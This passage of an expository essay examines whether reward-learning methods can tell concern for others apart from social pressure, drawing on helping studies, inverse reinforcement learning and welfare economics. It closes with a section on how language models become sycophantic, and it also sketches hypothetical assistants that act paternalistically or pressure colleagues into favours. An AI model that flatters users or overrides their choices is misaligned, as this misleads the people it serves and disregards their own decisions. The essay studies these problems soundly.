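The helpers' own accounts may also be wrong. Helping out of kindness is more flattering than helping because one couldn't say no, and some helpers may believe the flattering version. Zhao and Epley promised participants anonymity and let them answer in private, which should reduce deliberate exaggeration but not self-deception. The wording of the questions may have added to the error, because one of the two items about pressure described being forced by it, and a person who felt only some pressure might not have agreed with that.

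People overlook social influence when they explain their own behaviour. Bohns and Flynn describe a 2008 study in which messages on Californians' front doors encouraged them to save energy. Telling people what their neighbours were doing worked much better than telling them about the environment. Yet when the researchers surveyed households in another community, people rated their neighbours' behaviour as the least likely thing to influence them. If helpers overlook social influence too, the true share of photographers who acted partly from pressure could be well above 2%.

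Zhao and Epley acknowledge that people often explain their own minds badly. They reply that the helpers' stated motives fit their reported willingness and good mood, as well as other research, including brain imaging, in which helping makes people feel good. The first part of this reply is fairly weak, because a helper who wants to look or feel kind would also say she was willing and cheerful. The brain imaging is harder to dismiss as self-flattery, but it can't show why these particular strangers picked up a camera.

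The samples also favour willing helpers. In the garden, the questionnaire went only to people who had agreed to take the photo, and four of them declined to fill it in. The sample leaves out anyone who noticed the camera and took another path to avoid being asked.

Still, self-flattery can't easily explain all of the results. Helpers in the garden rated their inconvenience at 0.5 out of 10, and taking a photo is a small favour. The laboratory helpers also said that refusing would have been uncomfortable, so they weren't hiding every sign of pressure. For favours this small, it is reasonable to believe that most people who said yes were happy to do so. The same answers from people who had just given $10 to a persistent collector would deserve more suspicion.

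Zhao and Epley didn't ask helpers whether they would rather nobody had asked them, which is the most important question for identifying reluctant helpers. Mood is the nearest substitute. In a second garden experiment, the mood of people who took a photo for a stranger rose slightly, from 8.3 to 8.6 out of 10. In the laboratory, helpers' mood rose from 5.8 to 7.4, but most of them had also just finished a tedious task and won a dollar. Comparing them with people who had the same light workload but weren't asked for help would show how much of that rise came from helping.

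## Simulations of inferring altruism from behaviour

Researchers who infer people's motives from behaviour or questionnaires cannot check their inferences against the true motives. In a simulation, they choose the players' motives themselves and test whether a program can infer them from the players' behaviour.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

The program's task is hard because many reward functions explain any given behaviour equally well. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward function that gives everything the same score makes all behaviour optimal. Doubling every reward leaves the best choices unchanged. People who want different things may also act alike in the one situation the program has data on, as willing and reluctant givers do on the doorstep.

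The Boltzmann model rules out some candidates, because how often a person chooses an option indicates how much better she finds it. But it can't rule out others. Suppose a cook in a video game gets 5 extra points whenever she picks up an onion and loses 5 whenever she puts one down. If later points count as much as earlier ones, the changes cancel out and she cooks as before, so a program can't infer from her behaviour whether the extra points exist.

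Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that adding the same amount to the reward of every state does not change behaviour in any task. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a program does not need to identify the true reward function if all the plausible ones lead to the same outcome in its intended use.

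Watching people in more than one situation can reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives conditions under which rewards can be inferred from the behaviour of two agents who share those rewards but differ in their environment or patience. A reward function that explains one agent's behaviour but not the other's must be wrong. Exit options in the dictator game reduce the ambiguity in a similar way.

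### Altruism as a weight on other people's rewards

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this idea to players who may care about one another. They assume that each player i tries to maximise

R_i = r_i + λ_i × (the average of the other players' r).

Here r_i is the player's own interest, which depends on her actions and the state of the game, and λ_i is her altruism. A player with λ = 0 ignores the others, one with λ = 1 gives their average reward as much weight as her own, and one with a negative λ wants them to do badly.

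This λ is closer to concern for the recipient than the "altruism" parameter in the doorstep model is, because any warm glow would be part of r.

A program needs to see a cook with different partners to tell whether she is altruistic. Suppose Ann often passes onions to Bea, and the program infers from how often she does so that passing one is worth 2 units to her overall. Perhaps Ann likes passing onions and doesn't care about Bea. Or perhaps Ann loses 1 unit and Bea gains 3 each time, and Ann's λ is 1. Both explanations give a total of 2, so watching the pair for longer can't distinguish them.

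Now Ann works with Cal, who has no use for onions. If she likes passing them, doing so is still worth 2 units to her. If she was helping Bea, passing them is now worth −1 unit to her, and she will mostly stop. The difference between her totals with Bea and with Cal equals λ times the difference between what Bea and Cal gain, so in the second case 3 = λ × 3 and λ is 1. If Cal gained as much as Bea, we could not infer λ from the comparison.

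This calculation takes Bea's and Cal's gains as known. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a more general theorem in which the program has to infer everyone's rewards as well as everyone's λ. The argument has three steps:

- Even if the program knows every λ, watching one group leaves ambiguities like the extra points for onions.
- Watching a player in two groups removes most of them, provided that her partners behave differently enough for her actions to have different consequences. (Formally, a matrix built from those consequences must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.)
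- If every player appears in two such groups, the behaviour fixes every λ exactly, and fixes each player's own rewards up to a constant.

The requirement is less demanding than it may sound. For a two-player game, three players and three pairings are enough.

To see why the last step works, suppose the program estimates Ann's λ at twice its true value. It could still explain her behaviour by halving its estimate of what her partners gain. But the partners pursue their own rewards too, and if those rewards were half as large, the partners would make more mistakes than they do. The program could instead adjust its estimate of Ann's own rewards, but an adjustment that fits her behaviour with Bea wouldn't fit her behaviour with Cal.

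The theorem assumes that the program is given the players' exact behaviour and how consistently they choose well. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the theorem's condition on the groups is hard to check in practice, so they also tested how well programs do with limited data.

### Recovering altruism from simulated players

They devised two Bayesian methods. Each starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to different rewards and values of λ, and updates it using the players' moves.

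The direct method calculates how players with a candidate set of motives would behave if each responded to the others as the Boltzmann model predicts. It then favours candidates that make the observed moves probable. This is slow because the program has to solve the game again for every candidate.

The policy-oriented method first estimates how the players behave, without considering their motives. It then favours candidates under which that behaviour would be close to optimal. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two measures of closeness. The "stability gap" compares each player's behaviour with a Boltzmann response to the others' actual behaviour. The "imitation gap" is the most that any player could gain by changing her behaviour.

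The main test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four players were available, making four possible groups of three, and each player had a λ between −5 and 5. The program received 200 games of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four, so any advantage of using several groups did not come from extra data. The table shows the average squared error in λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1, with standard errors in brackets. The last two rows show existing methods that Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to estimate λ, but not to combine groups.

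| Method | Error with four groups | Error with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 (0.003) | 0.352 (0.133) |
| Direct | 0.040 (0.007) | 0.059 (0.008) |
| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 (0.156) | 1.431 (0.118) |
| Multi-agent marginal Q-learning | – | 0.855 (0.156) |
| Multi-agent adversarial method | – | 3.313 (0.435) |

The best method did much better with data from several groups. If random guessing means picking any λ from −5 to 5 with equal probability, an error of 0.024 means the estimate of λ is off by about 0.6, and an error of 0.352 means it is off by about 2.4. Being off by 2.4 could make a spiteful player look generous. Even being off by 0.6 could make a selfish player look as if she gave others more than half the weight she gave herself.

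The direct method did almost as well with one group as with four, which seems to conflict with the theory. This is probably because the simulated players responded to one another as the method assumes. Its prior could also help to choose between explanations that fitted the data equally well. The method was less reliable in four-player games, where its accuracy fell with more data. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that larger datasets made the equilibria harder to fit.

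The policy-oriented method also depended on the prior. Both methods recovered λ poorly when the prior on rewards was very vague or very narrow, and nobody knows which prior is right for real people. With an almost uniform prior, both methods' estimates of the players' own rewards were no better than guesses.

### An altruistic partner in the kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the inferred motives to build an assistant. In a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, three simulated chefs worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver soup, another to cook it, and the third to do both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0.

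After observing the two chefs, the program replaced one with an AI partner that pursued the replaced chef's inferred interests plus λ times the remaining chef's. Villin and Dimitrakakis varied λ from −8 to 8. If the program had inferred the remaining chef's interests correctly, a higher λ should have made that chef better off.

With the best method, the chef did almost exactly as well as with a partner that used everyone's true rewards. With multi-agent marginal Q-learning, raising λ didn't benefit the chef, and sometimes made the chef worse off. A larger λ made the AI partner work harder towards rewards that the program had wrongly inferred for the chef.

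Most of the best method's advantage over the rival method seems to have come from using all three pairs. The rival method used only one pair, and its error in the chef's results was 0.450, compared with 0.025 for the best method. When the best method also used only one pair, its error was 0.330.

### From simulated players to people

Several simplifications in these simulations matter for human helping. One is that the players knew one another's rewards, though the program did not. Villin and Dimitrakakis think this assumption is reasonable for people who know each other well, but a householder and a collector are usually strangers.

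Each player also had the same λ towards everyone. Real people care more about some recipients than others, which undermines the comparison between partners. If Ann stops passing onions when Cal arrives, she may have noticed that he doesn't need them, or she may care less about him.

Nobody in the simulations makes a request, either. A player's own interest r could include a dislike of refusing, but only if the description of the game's state included the request. Otherwise, the program has to account for the request's effect in some other way.

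This problem may affect a study of real people, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which 300 Americans played another version of *Overcooked*. Each controlled a chef who worked close to the onions and could pass some across a "cooperation bridge" to a chef who had further to walk. Passing an onion took time that the participant could have spent making soup. The participants didn't know that a computer controlled the other chef, which called for help every time it walked past the bridge empty-handed.

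Participants delivered 2,958 onions in the first round, 476 of them to the bridge. Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much participants valued the other chef having an onion, relative to having onions in their own pot. The estimate was 0.27 for participants who identified as Latino and 0.08 for those who identified as White. The reward function had 18 inputs, including the chef's position and whether there was an onion on the bridge, but none for the call for help.

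They then gave these values to AI agents in a new task where an agent with a good income could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. The agent with the value of 0.27 donated more often. But the poorer agent never asked for money, so applying the value to this task makes sense only if 0.27 measures concern for the other person. The value may also reflect how readily people respond to a call for help, and the two groups may differ partly in that readiness.

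Comparing these results with a round where the other chef stayed silent would show how much the call mattered. Oliveira and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but they acknowledge that they measured only behaviour, not intentions. They also suggest testing whether people behave in the donation task as the AI agents did.

### Adding a term for being asked

An example with invented numbers, which come from none of these studies, shows what can go wrong. Suppose a cook's log-odds of helping (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

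−1 + 1 × (the recipient benefits) + 2 × (someone asks),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Being asked therefore matters twice as much to her as doing any good.

Suppose also that her colleagues ask for help only when they need it, and that she never notices a need unless someone asks. The program then has data only on help that is both useful and requested, and on help that is neither. Her log-odds of helping are 2 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the program learns that benefit and request together add 3, but the data don't show how to divide the 3 between them. The table shows her true helping rates and the rates the program would predict under three different divisions.

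| Situation | True rate | All credit to benefit | All credit to request | Equal credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, useful | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Not asked, useful | 50% | 88% | 27% | 62% |
| Asked, useless | 73% | 27% | 88% | 62% |
| Not asked, useless | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

All three versions exactly fit the cases the program has seen. A program with no term for requests has to attribute all of the cook's help to the benefit it brings. It then predicts that she will offer useful help unprompted 88% of the time and refuse most useless requests. In fact, she offers such help half the time and agrees to most useless requests. The program that treated a donor's $8.59 gift as a sign of what she would give without pressure made the same kind of mistake.

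To separate the effect of benefit from the effect of a request, the program needs data on at least one of the two middle cases. If the cook gives useful help unasked 50% of the time, the log-odds there are 0, so benefit adds 1 and the request must add 2. Data on useless requests as well would test whether the two effects are additive. Modelling a cook who agreed to useful requests but refused useless ones would require a different formula.

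Ten observations of useful help that nobody requested would be too few. The 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and the estimated effect of benefit could lie anywhere from slightly below 0 to about 2.4. Discussing data on which chatbot answers people prefer, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that no method can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and that separating them takes a lot of data if they nearly always do.

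The requests should also be made at random. People tend to ask those who look willing, so a program could mistake a willing person's helpfulness for the effect of asking. The supermarket experiment near Boston avoided this problem because the researchers decided when the bell ringers spoke. The strangers who defaced library books were responding to something close to a useless request.

When a program can't observe the requests, indirect evidence such as a record of which streets the collectors visited may help. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) shows that a program can sometimes use such proxies to correct for hidden circumstances that affect both rewards and events. But the proxies have to carry enough information about those circumstances.

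Even all four helping rates wouldn't show whether the extra 2 came from pressure, empathy or learning of a need, or whether the cook would rather not be asked.

### Models of norms and reputation

No published method of reward learning seems to have a separate term for being asked, or for the social pressure not to refuse. The closest work models social norms. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) treats norms and desires as separate causes of what people do. A norm affects everyone in the same place, whereas desires vary between people. If one diner returns her tray, she may like tidiness, but if every diner does, there is probably a norm.

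In one experiment, 200 Americans read about a diner deciding whether to return a tray and a pedestrian deciding whether to drop litter. Participants thought people were more likely to comply if a norm existed, whether or not those people wanted to. For littering, a model with both norms and desires matched participants' inferences better than one with desires alone (correlations of 0.93 and 0.77). For the tray, both models' correlations were 0.94.

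The results concern what observers believe about other people's motives, and observers can be wrong. But the method could be useful for interpreting door-to-door donations. If people with very different interests all give more to the hospital when a collector is present, the collector's presence is a better explanation than a shared concern for the hospital.

Two other models could accommodate requests. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents pursue their own rewards until an event triggers an obligation, and then switch to fulfilling it. A request could be such an event. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* models how observers infer the motives of game-show contestants, including concern for reputation.

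Researchers who study motives in the laboratory often remove concerns about reputation on purpose. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* combines several motives in one model but leaves out reputation, because participants interacted anonymously and only once. This makes the other motives easier to measure, but such data can't show how much reputation would matter in other settings.

### Comparisons with hidden context

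Reward models for chatbots can also miss circumstances that affected people's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Hidden context can include the rater's identity, her mood, or the instructions she received.

The main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Poorer students need to know about Pell Grants, a form of American financial aid, but most users are well off and prefer answers that don't mention them. Suppose 20% of users gain 10 units from the information and 80% lose 1 unit. The average user gains 1.2 units, but four out of five comparisons favour answers that leave the grants out, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

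Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a standard reward model ranks answers by their "Borda count", which is the probability that a rater prefers the answer to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives and the hidden circumstances. The Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how strongly. The ranking still matches average benefit if hidden circumstances affect all answers in the same random way. But no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) builds on the same theorem to analyse what reward models learn from people with different aims.

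Averaging over hidden requests would have a similar effect on the program watching the cook. Suppose someone asks her for help 90% of the time, whether or not the help is useful, and the program can't detect the requests. It would learn that she helps 84% of the time when help is useful and 68% of the time when it isn't. It would estimate the effect of benefit at 0.9, close to the true value of 1, but greatly overestimate how often she helps when nobody asks. Hidden requests distort the estimated effect of benefit much more when people ask mainly for useful help.

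Chatbots are nearly always responding to a request, and both answers in a comparison respond to the same one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the predicted choice doesn't change if both scores are raised by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons therefore can't show how much being asked should count. They can show whether raters prefer answers that follow a request closely, but separating that from a preference for answers that serve the user requires examples where the two conflict.

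Users often rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves, which creates a further problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A reward model that has no information about who is asking may learn to favour jargon in answers to specialised questions, whoever asks them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward models give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, and a wide range suggests that something unseen affected the ratings. They tested this on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness ratings, 77% when it was trained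 only on the harmlessness ratings, and 53% when it was trained on both without labels to distinguish them.

The method can detect that something is missing, but not what it is. It also works only if the hidden circumstance varies between comparisons. If every rater felt the same pressure to approve of an answer, their ratings would agree, and the range of scores wouldn't show that anything was missing.

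## Arguments over which motives a learned reward should keep

Even if a program could separate concern for the recipient from dislike of refusing, its designers would still have to decide which of the two it should act on. Suppose Maya, a nurse, has agreed all twelve times her colleague Leo has asked her to cover his Saturday shift, and we know exactly why. In this example, with invented numbers, working the Saturday lowers her well-being by 5 units, even after the extra pay. Leo gains 4 units from the day off, which count as 2 to Maya because she gives his well-being half the weight of her own. Refusing him would cause her 4 units of discomfort.

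| | Lost Saturday | Concern for Leo | Discomfort of refusing | Total for Maya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo doesn't ask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leo asks, she covers | −5 | +2 | 0 | −3 |
| Leo asks, she refuses | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Maya says yes because −3 is better than −4, but she would rather Leo hadn't asked. A program with no term for pressure could fit her answer only by inferring that she gives Leo's well-being at least 1.25 times the weight of her own.

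A program that predicts Maya's answers must account for the 4 units, but it is less clear whether a program that acts for her should treat them as part of what she values.

### Choices that people would rather not face

The case for leaving the pressure out starts from the fact that Maya would avoid the request if she could. Her discomfort arises only when someone asks, so it gives her no reason to help Leo when nobody has asked. If an assistant learned from her record of agreeing and began to volunteer her for his shifts, she would lose 3 units each time without avoiding any discomfort.

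The economist Amartya Sen distrusted such records for a more general reason. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he criticised economists who define a person's preferences by her choices and her utility by her preferences. On those definitions, anyone who chooses consistently seems to be maximising her own utility, even if she is an altruist. Sen argued that personal welfare may be only one of several considerations behind a choice.

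Sen distinguished two forms of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. A person feels sympathy when other people's welfare affects her own, as when knowing about torture makes her feel sick. She shows commitment when she thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, even if knowing about it doesn't make her feel worse off. Sen called action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because someone who shares other people's pleasures and pains may increase her own utility by helping them.

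Maya might cover Saturdays for Leo because the thought of him missing his daughter's birthday makes her miserable. Or she might expect to be happier at home but go in because she thinks nurses should cover for one another. A third possible motive is that she dreads saying no to his face. A program that fits a single utility function to her choices will record all three as her own welfare.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that sympathy can be a feeling without any action. Maya would be glad of Leo's free Saturday whoever had arranged it. Her assistant could therefore satisfy her sympathy by finding an agency nurse who wanted the shift, which would also end the pressure. Finding a nurse would not satisfy a commitment to taking her turn, because that commitment concerns what Maya herself does. Peacock also argues that commitment differs from sympathy in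 the person's reason for acting, whatever the effect on her welfare. Maya may go in out of duty and enjoy the day, so a program can't identify commitment only by looking for choices that left people worse off.

Another approach leaves motives out. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes that, roughly speaking, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Maya works the twelve times Leo asks her, but stays at home when she can mark herself unavailable before he asks. If her options are simply working and staying at home, she has chosen each over the other, so the rule doesn't rank them. Neither her agreements nor her avoidance shows which option is better for her.

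We can also treat staying at home after refusing Leo as a different option from staying at home unasked, which makes Maya's choices consistent. She ranks not being asked first, covering second and refusing last, as in the table. This is a better argument than calling her agreement a mistake, because it takes all of her choices at face value. But describing options finely enough can make any behaviour consistent, so someone still has to say which differences matter.

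In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends basing welfare on people's choices because assumptions about their underlying objectives may be impossible to verify. This is a reason to be wary of any program's estimate of Maya's 4 units. It is easier to check whether she avoids requests when she can.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggests in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines could give little or no weight to sadism, even though it affects behaviour. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. This argument doesn't justify ignoring pressure, since Maya's dislike of refusing harms nobody else. Russell also raises a worry about removing envy that applies to pressure too. Someone who cares a lot about a neighbour but envies him can behave just like someone who cares a little, so a program that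 tries to remove one motive may remove part of another.

### Duties that people would keep

People also avoid things they think they ought to face. A man may let his father's calls ring out and still believe he should answer them. Similarly, Maya may dislike Leo's requests and still think it right to agree. Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can follow rules that go beyond pursuing their own goals, even if those goals include other people's good. If Maya follows such a rule, a program that ignored it would discard one of her values because she finds acting on it unpleasant.

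A person stands by an endorsed duty even when nobody is pressing her, whereas she would gladly be rid of mere pressure. Suppose Maya's assistant could give Leo such a good reason for her refusal that he thought no worse of her. This would solve her problem if she has only been giving in, but it would help her shirk if she thinks she should take her turn.

A reward function that records only that refusing lowers Maya's reward by 4 units doesn't distinguish these cases. *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality*, an essay on philanthropy, allows for choices shaped by restrictions people place on pursuing their own goals. A program could represent an endorsed duty as a similar restriction on what it may do for Maya.

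Guilt is harder to classify because it can persist without an audience. Maya may feel guilty because she believes she has let Leo down, or because she grew up in a family where nobody said no, even if she now thinks the feeling is silly. Her behaviour could be the same in both cases, so her assistant would have to ask her, but people don't always know their own motives or report them honestly.

A norm of answering requests can also benefit people who find each request a nuisance. Suppose Leo would gain 8 units from a Saturday off instead of 4. Maya would value his gain at 4, so covering would leave her 1 unit worse off and she would still prefer not to be asked. But if Leo covers for her another week on the same terms, each loses 5 units once and gains 8 once, so both end up 3 units ahead, without counting their concern for each other. If assistants helped every nurse avoid all such requests,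 the nurses would all be worse off.

The norm is worth having only if the favours are large enough and people return them. If the gain were 4, trading shifts would leave each nurse 1 unit worse off. Maya has covered twelve shifts without asking for any in return, so Leo has had all the benefit. In any case, a program could measure the norm's value by counting the benefits to both nurses directly, without including Maya's discomfort in her reward function.

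Maya's reluctance also doesn't show that she was wrong, by her own standards, to agree once Leo had asked, because refusing is the worst outcome in the table. An assistant that ignored the 4 units of discomfort completely would compare −3 with 0 and send Leo a polite refusal in her name, which would leave her at −4 if she minded that as much as refusing him herself. The discomfort makes her worse off, so her assistant should try to spare her it, but should not mistake it for a wish to work on Saturdays.

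### Information and permission

When Leo asks Maya for something, he puts pressure on her, but she also learns that he may need help and that she has his permission to provide it. These are good reasons to do what he asks, even if nobody would mind a refusal.

How much a request reveals about a person's needs depends on when they make it. Suppose Leo badly needs the day off on one Saturday in ten. If he asks on 90% of those Saturdays and 5% of the others, a request raises the probability that he needs the day from 10% to 67%. If he instead asks on half of the others, the probability rises only to 17%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence. Such a machine could treat Leo's requests as evidence of need but give them less weight if he asked every week.

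Permission matters even when the need is obvious. Suppose Leo's calendar shows that his daughter has a concert on Saturday. Maya's assistant might be 95% sure that he would like the day off, but if it gave Maya his shift without consulting him, he would lose a day's pay without having had the chance to decide for himself. A request from Leo would remove that objection. Russell notes that a person can want something but prefer going without it to getting it with a machine's help, in which case the machine should not help. He allows a possible exception for help the person could never detect, but adds that people may have preferences about that too.

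Leo can give permission only for what is his. He can let Maya take his shift, but asking her to take it doesn't entitle him to her time on Saturday.

An assistant that ignored requests and acted on its own view of people's interests would be paternalistic, even if it were usually right about those interests. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) defines a society as paternalistic if it would overrule someone on a choice that affects only that person. Such a society may still agree with the person about which outcomes are good. For example, a car passenger and the government both want the passenger to avoid injury, but the government may be more cautious about the risk and insist on a seat belt.

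Suppose Leo wants to sleep late and asks his assistant to give his shift to an agency nurse who is keen to work. The assistant calculates that he needs the money more than the sleep, and leaves him on the rota. That is paternalistic, because the decision mainly affects Leo. The assistant should have warned him about the money and then done as he asked. If Maya were covering the shift instead, the decision would also affect her Saturday, so Leo's wishes alone wouldn't settle it.

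A similar objection applies to an assistant that disregards Maya's duties for her own good. If she has thought about it and wants to take her turn, marking her unavailable overrules her.

An assistant can respect requests in this way without being sycophantic. The shopkeeper who wanted a spreadsheet showing that her shop would break even was entitled to decide about her lease, but she needed to know that the sales assumptions were too optimistic. The assistant can tell her this and still leave the decision to her.

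### Adding up people who care about each other

Suppose the designers leave the pressure out of the learned reward but keep Maya's concern for Leo. If one assistant serves both nurses, Leo's well-being appears in both his own preferences and Maya's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare from preferences about what is best overall, and warns that adding up the preferences a system elicits may not measure total welfare.

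Russell's treatment in *Human Compatible* shows how the problem arises. He imagines a world with two people, Alice and Bob, whose utilities are

U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA × w_A.

Here w is a person's own well-being, including shelter, warmth and safety. The "caring factors" C_AB and C_BA are weights on the other person's well-being, like the altruism weight λ in the cooking simulations. A robot, Robbie, maximises the sum of the two utilities, so it gives Alice's well-being a weight of 1 + C_BA, which is larger if Bob cares about her.

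In the nurses' case, suppose Leo doesn't care about Maya at all. If she covers his shift, her well-being falls by 5 and his rises by 4, a net loss of 1. But Robbie counts Leo's gain twice, once in full as his and again at half weight as Maya's, which adds 2 and brings the total to +1. Robbie would therefore put her on the rota without anyone having asked, though this would leave her 3 units worse off even after including the value she places on Leo's gain.

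Russell accepts that a kind person may end up with less well-being than a selfish one. He argues that Bob would be at peace with this and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself. He suggests thinking of Alice as Bob's newborn daughter. But Russell's equations generally imply that Bob would welcome such a transfer. Suppose Robbie has 100 units of a resource to divide, and each person's well-being is the square root of their share. Alice is selfish, and Bob cares about her as much as about himself, so C_BA is 1.

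| Alice's share | Bob's share | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 | 22.36 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 21.21 |

Robbie gives Alice 80 and Bob 20, which produces the highest possible sum. Bob has more overall utility than Alice, as Russell says he may, but he would prefer an equal split. Bob would also want more than Robbie gives him if the numbers were different. At the split that maximises the sum, moving a little from Alice to Bob leaves the sum almost unchanged, so Bob must gain because Alice loses. (The argument can fail if Alice already has everything.) Bob's preferences already give Alice's well-being full weight, and Robbie counts it again when he adds her utility to Bob's.

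Economists face a related problem when they ask people what a public project is worth to them. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes another Alice and Bob, who could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. Each would pay $100 for a room of their own and $50 for the other to have one, so the benefits seem to total $300, more than the extra rent. But if they split that rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them, and each also minds the other's loss. Bergstrom argues that if we count Alice's pleasure in Bob's room, we must also count her concern about his higher rent.

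Russell's formula counts both, so Robbie would turn the apartment down. With two people, the formula gives one more weight than the other only when they care about each other unequally, as Maya and Leo do.

Leaving altruism out of the sum can also give the wrong answer. If a mother would gladly lose 5 units so that her son could gain 4, both of them want the change, but it would fail a test that adds up only their private gains and losses. Bergstrom shows that a test based on private values can reject changes that would make everyone better off by their own altruistic standards. He also notes an objection from the economist Hanemann, who thinks valuations based on altruism are as legitimate as any others.

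Mori lets people's concern for others affect only how much weight each person's own interests receive, and proves that a society must treat altruism this way if it always defers to people on choices that affect only themselves. The proof assumes that people don't mind how their outcomes compare with other people's, so it would not cover Maya if she resented working more Saturdays than anyone else. By contrast, Mori reports a result by Eden and Piacquadio that if society must approve of whatever raises everyone's full utility, altruism included, then people's concern for others almost entirely determines what society should do.

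Mori's proposed weights don't protect Maya either. They use the geometric mean of everyone's views about how much one person's interests should count relative to another's. Suppose Leo gives Maya's well-being an eighth of the weight he gives his own, while Maya gives his half the weight she gives hers. The ratio of Leo's weight to Maya's is then 8 in his view and 1/2 in hers. The geometric mean is 2, so Leo's interests would count twice as much as Maya's, compared with 1.33 times under Russell's sum. Mori acknowledges that the method would reproduce people's prejudices and could favour those with many friends.

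For an assistant serving two people, it seems better to count each person's own well-being once and leave them free to give. Bob would get 50 units and could pass some to Alice if he cared about her more than about himself. Maya would keep her Saturday unless she offered it. Warm glow should still count, because it is part of the giver's own well-being. If Maya's 2 units were pleasure in helping instead of concern for Leo, there would be no double counting, and covering the shift would produce a real net gain of 1.

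### An assistant for each nurse

Most people would want an assistant that works mainly for them. Russell imagines a perfectly impartial robot that refuses to make its hungry owner's dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Nobody would buy such a robot, so he concludes that robots will need some loyalty to their owners.

Maya's assistant should infer from her twelve agreements that she will probably agree again, but not that she wants the shifts. It should not volunteer her or refuse for her without her permission. When Leo isn't waiting for an answer, it should ask her which requests she would like to receive. With the numbers above, she would be glad to hear from him whenever he stood to gain more than 10 units, perhaps because his father was in hospital. She might also accept requests worth between 5 and 10 units to him if he returned the favour. With her agreement, the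 assistant could mark her unavailable for the rest. If she says she wants to cover every time, it should respect that, though it might mention that she has never asked Leo to cover for her.

Leo's assistant could draw a more convenient conclusion from the same record, that Leo should ask Maya first and in person. An assistant trained only on whether Leo gets his Saturdays off would probably learn to do this, because Maya's loss never appears in its feedback. Leo's assistant should instead infer that her agreement is weak evidence that she is willing. To get better evidence, it could post the request to all the nurses, say honestly how much Leo needs the day and offer a swap. Someone who says yes when they could easily have ignored the message is more likely to be willing, and Leo may value willing help more.

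This would make Leo less likely to get his day off, and he might object. By Russell's equations, he would give up a Saturday worth 4 units to spare Maya a loss of 5 only if he gave her well-being more than 80% of the weight of his own. Most colleagues probably don't care about each other that much, so an assistant that served only Leo's preferences would keep asking her. There should therefore be a limit on what the assistant does for him. It can pass on his request, but it should not try to make the request harder to refuse.

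## Training studies on the origins of sycophancy

Real assistants, like Leo's, might become too eager to please because of what their training rewards, or might learn the habit from people who found it hard to say no. Researchers have started to investigate this by testing models at successive points in training.

### Copying the helper or pleasing the asker

Language models may become sycophantic by imitating human helpers. They first learn to predict text, and a lot of text records people responding to requests, sometimes by giving in. A model that predicts these replies well will reproduce the compliance, whatever the reason for it. Developers then usually train the model on example answers, and the people who wrote those may also have gone along with requests they should have questioned.

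Sycophancy could also arise without any reluctant helpers, if raters prefer answers that agree with them. A rater is in the asker's place, like a charity collector who grades householders on how they answer the door. If collectors give the best grades to people who donate, a machine that learns from those grades will donate too, even if no householder ever minded refusing.

The point in training at which sycophancy appears is a clue to where it came from. Developers usually train an assistant in stages:

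- Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which can continue a text but isn't yet an assistant.
- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy example answers.
- Preference training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that win comparisons.
- Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems and code.

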